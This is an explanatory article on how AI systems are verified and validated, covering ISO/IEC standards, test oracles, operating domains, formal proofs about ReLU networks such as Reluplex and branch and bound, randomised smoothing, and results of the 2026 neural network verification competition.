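# How AI systems are verified and validated: proof, testing, expert review, simulation and field trials, and the limits of each

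## What it means to verify and validate an AI system

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it, and often again while it is in service. In verification, they check whether the system meets its specification, a statement of what it must and must not do that is precise enough to check. In validation, they check whether the system serves its intended use, whatever the specification contains. Both practices came to artificial intelligence (AI) from software and systems engineering. The methods for AI systems include mathematical proof, tests on fixed sets of questions, expert review, simulation and trials in real use.

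The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define verification and validation in a 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the report, validation means confirming, from objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Verification means confirming, also from objective evidence, that it fulfils "specified requirements". The notes to the definitions explain that validation shows that the engineers built the right system, while verification shows that they built the system right.

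### A system that passes one check and fails the other

Suppose a car has an automatic emergency braking system that monitors the road ahead with a camera and a radar. A neural network, a mathematical function whose many numerical settings are determined by training on examples, detects pedestrians and other vehicles. Other software applies the brakes if a collision is close. The manufacturer's specification requires the car to stop short of an adult who crosses in front of it, in daylight, at any speed up to 50 km/h. Engineers stage that crossing with a dummy on a test track 300 times across the speed range, and the car stops every time. The system has passed verification, as far as track tests can show.

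An automatic braking system can meet its specification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification sets no limit on false alarms, and once customers have the car, it brakes hard every few days for the shadow of a bridge or a steel plate in the road. After a few such jolts, drivers switch the system off, so it no longer prevents collisions. The manufacturer should add a limit on false alarms, but someone has to notice the omission first. Verification would not reveal it, because verification only checks the system against its specification.

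A chatbot that gives medical advice can go wrong in the same way. It is built on a language model, a neural network that produces text after training on a very large amount of it. Suppose the specification requires the chatbot's answers to match those of a group of doctors on 95 of 100 written questions, and it matches them on 97. Each written question includes the patient's age, symptoms and current medicines. Real users leave out the medicines they already take because they don't know they matter, and the chatbot answers anyway, where a doctor would have asked about them.

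Both examples involve a badly drafted specification. The gap can also come from the data, through what data scientists call target leakage. This happens when the training data contain information that won't be available when the system has to make its prediction. For instance, a model that predicts a disease from hospital records might rely on a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such models tend to be very accurate in evaluation and poor in production. If the specification only requires a certain accuracy on records that contain the same kind of information, the model will meet it.

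ISO and IEC also accept that a failure on a functional test can be impossible to resolve, and that a system whose results vary may still be useful for its purpose.

In machine learning, "validation" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Validation data are the examples a team uses to compare and tune candidate models, while test data are used to assess the final model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives both meanings of "validation" in adjacent entries. A good score on validation data is a step in building a model and does not establish whether the product serves its users.

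### What conventional checking takes for granted

According to TR 24028, trust in conventional software rests partly on architecture (redundancy, or monitoring of the critical functions) and partly on verification and validation of the code. The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that verification and validation "relies on the fact that the behaviour of the system is known and deterministic". ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020) defines a deterministic system as one that always produces the same outputs and final state from the same inputs and starting state.

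Testing a program that adds 20% tax to a price depends heavily on these assumptions. The tester picks a price of 50, works out by hand that the answer should be 60, runs the program and compares. One run is enough for that price, because every run will give the same result. Since the tester can read the code and see that every price goes through the same line of arithmetic, a correct result for 50 is decent evidence that the result for 51 will also be correct.

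Engineers let a system learn its behaviour from data when they can't write down the rule it should follow. Nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what makes part of an image a pedestrian, so engineers supply labelled examples, and the network arrives at a rule that no person wrote. According to ISO and IEC, a developer's interpretation of the written specification already shifts it a little, and training on data then shifts the result again.

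A partial specification is still possible. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on checking AI systems, contains a typical one: given a reference picture of a dog, the system must also label any slightly darker or lighter version of that picture "dog". This is precise enough to check, and even to prove, but it covers only versions of a picture that somebody has already labelled, not other pictures of dogs.

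Variable outputs are a separate difficulty, and they affect the two example systems differently. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. A single passed run does not settle even that one question, so the requirement has to be a rate, such as no more than one dangerous answer in a given number of thousands. The braking network may well be deterministic in the standard's sense once its settings are fixed, but the other word, "known", is harder to satisfy. The draft's list of difficulties includes instability under slight changes of input. Adversarial examples, for instance, are inputs that somebody has altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. The tester who could reason from 50 to 51 cannot reason as confidently from one photograph to a nearly identical one.

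The conditions in which a system operates also change. ISO/IEC's draft mentions that companies tested autonomous driving on roads full of human drivers, and that traffic will differ from those test conditions as more autonomous vehicles arrive. Software updates and new data also change the system itself. A pass therefore applies to the system and conditions at the time of the check, and engineers have to decide which later changes call for a new one.

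### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is any source a tester can use to determine the correct output. For the tax program, a pocket calculator is enough. Many AI tasks have no oracle, and ISO/IEC's 2020 guidelines on testing AI-based systems identify this as the main challenge, because testers find it hard to determine the expected result and therefore whether the test passed.

The severity of the problem depends on the test as much as on the system. On the track, the braking system has a good oracle because the engineers placed the dummy themselves and know that the car should have stopped. With a thousand hours of recorded traffic, somebody has to decide whether the person half hidden behind a parked van was about to step out. For the chatbot, two competent doctors will word the same advice differently, and on some questions, such as whether a headache can wait until Monday, they will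 disagree on the substance. Labels from human annotators make the tester's work easier but don't remove the doubt. These labels are usually called "ground truth", but ISO/IEC note in their 2025 specification that the term does not imply that the labels consistently match the real world.

TR 24028 presents the oracle problem as a difficulty with non-deterministic software, which seems too narrow. A program that returns the same answer every time can lack an oracle if nobody knows the true answer. A program that shuffles a pack of cards at random has an easy one, since anybody can check that all 52 cards are still there. Repeating a test helps with randomness but doesn't supply a missing oracle, so the two difficulties need different remedies.

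When testers have no oracle, they can use back-to-back testing, in which they run a second version of the system on the same inputs and treat its outputs as the expected results. The second version is called a "pseudo-oracle". The more independent the two versions are, the better this works. Two braking networks trained on the same recordings may miss the same cyclist, and the test will then pass because their outputs agree. Testers can also use metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the outputs must relate when the tester changes the input in a known way.

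### The operating domain

Since no tester can try every input, a claim about an AI system needs to state the conditions it covers. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions and inputs for which its makers intend it to work. The braking system's domain might include speeds from 10 to 80 km/h, dry and wet roads, daylight and street lighting, but exclude snow. The chatbot's domain might include adults who write in English about common complaints, but exclude emergencies.

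ISO and IEC use a related term, "operating perimeter", for AI in machines that act physically, and they treat it as something to be found by experiment. Engineers run the machine in climatic chambers and under controlled vibration and shock until they know where it stops working. The measured perimeter may differ from the intended domain, and any gap is itself a finding. A chatbot's boundary is harder to enforce. A car can measure its own speed and switch a function off above 80 km/h, but a chatbot has to detect from the text alone that a question from a user with chest pain is outside its domain.

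### The methods in ISO/IEC TR 24028

Clause 9.10 of TR 24028 gives a short, convenient list of the methods in use. It begins with formal methods, which are mathematical. They can yield measures for neural networks such as the "maximum stable space", which is roughly how far inputs can differ from the training examples without changing the classification.

Empirical testing includes three techniques. Metamorphic testing, which ISO and IEC recommend for systems with an oracle problem, involves running the system repeatedly and comparing the results with one another. Expert panels review the outputs of systems meant to replace expert judgement, though the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that experts disagree. Benchmarking measures performance on carefully designed data sets, often public ones used to compare competing systems.

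Comparing an AI system with humans is a fallback where no automated evaluation exists. It is also a condition for using AI in activities that societies traditionally license, such as driving and medicine, on the reasoning that nobody should deploy a system there without evidence that it performs no worse than a person. The comparison requires a threshold, and the threshold requires data samples that represent the task.

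Tests in simulated environments include the physical trials described above and tests in virtual worlds, which ISO and IEC consider useful where the number of possible situations is "almost infinite". In field trials, engineers try the system out in real use, because test environments differ from actual operating conditions. Risk limits these trials, since whether engineers may try a system out on the public depends on what happens when it fails. Medical AI may have to go through clinical investigations that resemble the trials of a new drug.

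ISO and IEC write that "a combination of multiple approaches would typically be needed" to reach acceptable levels of trustworthiness. They leave those levels outside the scope of their report, so it gives no rule for deciding when a combination is enough. Engineers usually argue that it is enough in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

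### How the ISO/IEC 42119 series divides the ground

The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing, but most of it is unfinished. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, links AI testing to existing software testing standards and uses risk to choose which tests to run. It adds two levels that AI needs, data quality tests and model tests, to the familiar sequence of unit, integration, system and acceptance tests. The new levels typically come between unit and integration tests.

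The first draft of Part 3, which went to a vote in July 2025, groups formal methods, simulation and evaluation as "V&V analysis", which "complements but does not involve" testing. ISO referred the draft back to the committee in October 2025. On 20 August 2026, the web store of ANSI, the American standards body, still listed the redraft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), as a draft, though it may have been published since.

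ISO/IEC's first draft doesn't separate analysis from testing as clearly as the names suggest. A proof about a network plainly differs from a test, because nobody has to run the network on examples. But the draft also counts performance benchmarking and user acceptance testing as evaluation, and therefore as analysis, while TR 24028 lists benchmarking under empirical testing and Part 2 lists acceptance testing as a test level. Part 2 also defines testing as activities that help people discover or evaluate the properties of an item, which is so broad that a benchmark run surely qualifies. Knowing whether a method is labelled analysis or testing is therefore little help in judging how much a pass is worth.

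Two further parts are relevant to systems like the medical chatbot. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The list in TR 24028 does not include this method. Part 7 was still a project in late August 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN. Part 8 covers the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text. Singapore proposed it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and by June 2026 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* was an approved work item with a working group draft.

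### Four questions about a passed check

Four questions clarify what a passing result establishes, whatever the method is called. What exactly is the claim? Which inputs does it cover? How strong is the support for it (proof, statistical bound or judgement)? Does it apply to the network alone, the whole system, or the system in use? Four invented results show how widely the answers can differ.

| Claim | Inputs | Strength | Object |
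|---|---|---|---|
| The output stays "pedestrian" when the picture gets slightly darker or lighter | Every picture within a set brightness range of one photograph | Proof | Braking network |
| The car stops short of the dummy in at least 99% of crossings | Crossings like the 300 on the test track | Statistical bound | Whole car |
| The answers are safe | The 200 answers that the doctors read | Judgement | Whole chatbot |
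| Drivers with the system have fewer collisions | The roads and drivers of a one-year trial | Statistical bound | Braking system in use |

A strong result can be narrow in scope. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on the robustness of neural networks, distinguishes proving that a system maintains its performance from demonstrating it statistically. Proof is stronger, provided that the tool is sound, meaning that everything it reports as proved is true. But the proof in the first row covers only a single photograph, and the weaker evidence in the last row is much closer to what a buyer of the car wants to know.

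The fourth question is easy to skip because people call all three objects "the system". Teams often evaluate a model in isolation, but ISO and IEC warn in TR 24028 that this cannot detect defects in how the model's data sources are handled. For example, a braking network can make no errors on stored images but receive its images half a second late in the car. Other failures appear only when a person is involved. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives two examples from driving: a driver who relies on the automation so much that he stops watching the road, and a driver who causes an accident by overriding a system that was behaving correctly. Engineers would not find the second failure by testing the car without a driver.

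## How a property of a neural network is proved

To prove a property of a neural network, engineers first write it as a claim about the network's inputs and outputs, in a form that a program can process. A program called a verifier then determines whether any input in a stated range violates the claim. A pass covers every input in that range, including those no tester would try.

A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A ReLU node is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative.

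### One property from start to finish

Take a tiny network with one input x, two ReLU nodes and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Here y is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Nobody can find such a bound just by looking at a real network, so a verifier has to derive it mechanically. Suppose the engineers want to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The claim has a precondition on the input, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and a postcondition on the output, y ≤ 1.5. The verifier writes the network as a list of constraints with a name for every intermediate value: a = x, b = −x, p = ReLU(a), q = ReLU(b), y = p + q. It then adds the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition, y > 1.5, to the list. If some set of values satisfies the whole list, its value of x is a counterexample, an input within the specified range for which the property fails. If the verifier shows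 that no such values exist, it has proved the property.

With only two ReLUs, the verifier can check all four combinations of active and inactive nodes. Once it assumes that a node is active or inactive, the ReLU becomes a linear equation, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve lists of linear constraints quickly. If the first node is active and the second inactive, then y = x, and y > 1.5 contradicts x ≤ 1. The opposite case leads to a contradiction in the same way. If both are active or both inactive, x and y must be 0, which also contradicts y > 1.5. Since y > 1.5 is impossible in all four cases, the property is proved.

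Verifiers usually report this result as "unsat", because nothing satisfies the constraints, and a counterexample as "sat". The words are easy to misread, since "sat" means the property fails. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.9, the verifier could have returned x = 0.95, and anyone could have confirmed the failure by running the network once on that input. A verifier can also run out of time before determining whether the property holds.

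### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "proved" would be complete. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw because it can lead a verifier to report a false property as proved, whereas an incomplete verifier may only leave some true properties unproved.

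Developers sometimes give up soundness or completeness for speed or simplicity. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of both among the entrants to this annual contest between verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It looks for a counterexample, then tries a quick method of proof, and returns "unknown" if that fails, so it is incomplete. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of IIT Gandhinagar, runs the network on many well-spread inputs, then searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it reports the property as proved. Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because an input that the tool did not try may still violate the property.

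### Why the problem is NP-complete

Checking every case is sound and complete, but a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ cases. For n = 300, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check.

A verification method that is fast for every neural network is unlikely to exist. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes a very long time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm for any of them is fast on every instance.

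Membership in NP is the easy half: a proposed counterexample is only an input, and running the network on it shows whether it works. For the hard half, Katz and colleagues used a network to encode 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with the terms t₁, t₂ and t₃ becomes

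1 − ReLU(1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃)

The clause equals 1 if at least one term is 1, because the ReLU then gives 0, and it equals 0 if all three terms are 0. A network that adds up n such clauses can reach an output of n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

One step in the printed proof is wrong, but the theorem still holds once that step is corrected. A network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the construction has to rule out the values in between, such as 0.5. The expression that Katz and colleagues add to do this equals 0 at x = 0.5, and their condition allows 0, so 0.5 is not ruled out. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 fixes this, because within that range the expression is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

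### Reluplex and the collision avoidance networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real instances are much easier. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most case splits by postponing them. It represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function while it repairs the constraints one at a time.

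The worked example in the Reluplex paper uses the same equations as the tiny network above. The input lies between 0 and 1, and Reluplex must determine whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. Now y no longer equals p + q, so it raises p to 0.5. That breaks the first ReLU, whose incoming sum a is still 0, so it raises a to 0.5, then raises x to match a, and finally sets b to −0.5. The second ReLU's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative sum. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex returns x = 0.5 as a solution, without having split either ReLU into cases.

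If Reluplex keeps having to repair the same ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. In the experiments, it did this only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other variables. If the sum entering a node can no longer be negative, that node must be active and needs no split of its own. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

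The method was tried on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and its developers had trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 MB, to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the aircraft follows the option with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can miss errors at inputs between the ones they test.

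On 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property required the score of "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The work took more than four and a half days (394,517 seconds).

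The counterexamples were at least as informative as the proofs. One showed that a network differed from the original table, which the team planned to correct by retraining. Reluplex also found that in 35 of 36 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring option for a distant aircraft. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. In that case the specification was wrong, and the failed verification helped with validation.

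In 2026, VNN-COMP set 186 ACAS Xu problems based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all of them. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but the methods have also changed. Researchers still build on the older method, Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, is a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

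### Interval bounds, linear relaxation, and branch and bound

The leading tools now begin by computing limits on what each node can output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer. In the tiny network, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The engineers needed an upper limit of 1.5, so a limit of 2 is too loose to prove the property.

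The bound is correct but loose. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they are never both 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each one separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x. Small overestimates like this accumulate over many layers.

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both nodes gives

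y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the property holds with a margin. In general, for a node whose sum z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For the lower line, the verifier can use sz with any slope s between 0 and 1, because all such lines stay at or below the ReLU.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 also works here. For x between 0 and 1, the second node is always 0, so even plain intervals show that y is at most 1. When x is negative, the first node is 0 instead, and the same bound holds.

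Relaxation alone was enough for that network, but a slight change shows why verifiers also need splitting. Suppose the network is y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The upper line for the first node is (x + 1)/2. The second node is subtracted, so it needs a lower line, for which the best slope is 1/4. Together these lines give y ≤ 0.75, which is too loose to prove the property, and no other slope gives a tighter bound. After a split at x = 0, both nodes output 0 in the left half, so y = 0 there. In the right half, the first node is exactly x, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so the property holds on both halves.

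In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the whole problem, and if the bound doesn't prove the property, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts it has proved, splits the rest again, and stops when nothing remains or it finds a counterexample. It can split the input range, which suits a network with five inputs, or the state of a ReLU node, which suits a network that takes in thousands of pixels. For ReLU networks the procedure can be complete, because a part in which every node has a fixed state is linear and the verifier can solve it exactly. PyRAT, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, is complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

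α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in both 2025 and 2026, combines the two techniques. It adjusts the slopes of the lines step by step to tighten the bounds, and it runs on graphics processors.

### Local robustness and certified accuracy

Engineers can write a postcondition for ACAS Xu because they know what an aircraft should do in a given geometry. Image classifiers rarely have such a rule, so most proofs about them concern local robustness: the output class stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. Katz and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single input value. At a distance of 2/255, each colour value in an image, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by up to 2, and all of them may change at once. The negated postcondition is that some other class scores at least as high as the original.

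Proofs take much longer as the distance grows. At one of five input points that Katz and colleagues chose for an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved robustness at a distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds and at 0.1 in 14,560 seconds. At another point it proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the largest safe distance there lies between the two. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and so twice as many ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

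Researchers repeat the check over a whole test set to measure certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Kaulen measured it for six networks after certified training, which penalises bad worst-case bounds as well as wrong answers. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, collections of small images with 10 and 200 classes respectively. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, was allowed up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Ladner and colleagues report the results.

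| Images and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

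The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, so the certified accuracies in the table are lower bounds. In the first row, the 658 timeouts are 6.58% of the images. If all of those images were robust, the true figure would be 72.62% instead of 66.04%. The same calculation gives 74.61% for the wide network, so it may well be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

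Making a network more robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The networks that Kaulen trained for a distance of 8/255 classify about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained for 2/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to work through every layer, which limits how large a network it can handle. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. Engineers add random noise to the input many times, classify each noisy copy, and take the most common class as the result. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and does not cover the original network's output for a single image.

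Cohen and colleagues give the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let pA be the probability of the most common class under the noise, pB the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution. The vote then stays the same for every input within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A more decisive vote of 0.99 to 0.01 raises the radius to 1.16, and a close vote of 0.6 to 0.4 lowers it to 0.13. More noise increases the radius if the votes stay the same, but they usually don't, because noisier images are harder to classify.

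The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 gives a distance of 0.43. A radius of 0.64 covers that change but not a change of 8/255 to every value, which gives a distance of 1.74.

The formula holds because two noise distributions with nearby centres overlap heavily, so no classifier can vote very differently on them. Moving the centre by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most d/σ each. The runner-up class cannot overtake the top class until these two shifts together close the gap between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB), and solving for d gives the radius. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the classifier. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to other kinds of noise and to attackers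 who change the labels in the training data.

In practice, nobody knows pA exactly. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the label "pedestrian", the engineers can say with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.90, and they use 0.90 in the formula. The certificate is therefore statistical and has a small, known chance of being wrong, unlike a proof from a sound verifier.

### The 2026 verification competition

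*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen neural network verifiers, which their developers compare in the VNN-COMP competition. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026, up from the eight teams that Kaulen and colleagues recorded a year earlier. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All entrants use the same file formats, and the organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150, so a tool that guessed would need more than 15 correct results per error to score above zero.

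The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Since 2026, the counterexample must respect the input limits exactly. The regular track had 3,373 problems. The last column below combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Decided | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or missing counterexample |
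|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
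| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The leading tool in VNN-COMP decided 94% of the problems. Participants vote on the competition's benchmarks, and many of the proposals come from teams that also enter tools. The 94% therefore applies to problems that this community considers worth attempting, and a buyer's network may be nothing like them.

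Agate's 955 errors come at least partly from a late bug that garbled its counterexamples, according to its author, David Shriver. A garbled counterexample does little harm, since running the network exposes it at once. A false proof is far worse, and the competition catches one only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No other tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also had ten wrong results on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs are somewhat suspect, though they may all be correct.

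Two benchmarks address this problem. The first consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, using constructions like the one in the NP-completeness proof. The second contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search. α,β-CROWN's only error was on the second benchmark, as were eight of NeuralSAT's 94 errors.

Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from instructions in plain language. They built it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, and it scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. The result is impressive but slightly uncomfortable, because trusting one of its proofs now means trusting a program that a language model wrote. So far the evidence that Vibecheck is sound consists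 of tests, including 1,947 proofs that no competitor refuted. A better safeguard would be to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and some in the contest are smaller still, while VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems undecided. It also decided only 38 of 60 problems on the networks from Kaulen's certified training, though he had deliberately included problems that had timed out before. Difficulty depends more on how many nodes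 could be either active or inactive within the allowed range of inputs, and a small change to an image may leave most nodes fixed even in a huge network.

No benchmark in the contest involves a full chatbot. The closest one uses questions to medical assistants and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden nodes sorts the lists into two classes. The property to be proved is that the network gives the same class to every point in a box drawn around the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers.

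## What a proof about an AI system does not cover

A sound verifier proves a property of a network as a mathematical object. The safety of the car or chatbot that uses the network also depends on whether the property expresses what people want, whether the deployed program computes the same function as the network in the proof, and whether the proof's assumptions about the outside world are true. For the largest networks, a verifier may be unable to prove anything useful.

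### Requirements without a formula

The requirement that a car never miss a pedestrian is clear in English, but engineers can't prove that a camera network meets it, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. If someone could, the car could use that definition to detect pedestrians and wouldn't need the network.

Proofs of local robustness, the usual substitute, cover only very small regions around labelled photographs. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a pedestrian's dark coat has the value 30 and the wall beside it has the value 200. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the side, some values change by 170. A proof at a distance of 2/255 allows each value to change by at most 2, so it doesn't cover that change, or the same photograph shifted by one pixel.

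One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator takes a distance and four numbers for other features, and draws a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Engineers can write this property down exactly, but a proof of it covers only images that the generator can draw.

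Even when a requirement has been written as a formula, engineers have to translate it into the network's terms. A requirement on a car is about metres and seconds, while the network receives scaled numbers and returns scores. *Vehicle* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking proofs about these two sets of quantities. Engineers usually write the specification three times, for three different tools, so a mistake in one version can leave them with a valid proof of the wrong property.

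The difficulty is greater for text. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They instead use a program that gives a definite verdict on each response, such as Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for toxicity. Anything they prove using Detoxify is about its verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

### Floating-point arithmetic

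Proofs about networks usually assume real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The result depends on the precision and on the order of the additions, and both vary between machines.

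Rounding can break a property that is true of the exact function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function. In exact arithmetic, its output never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

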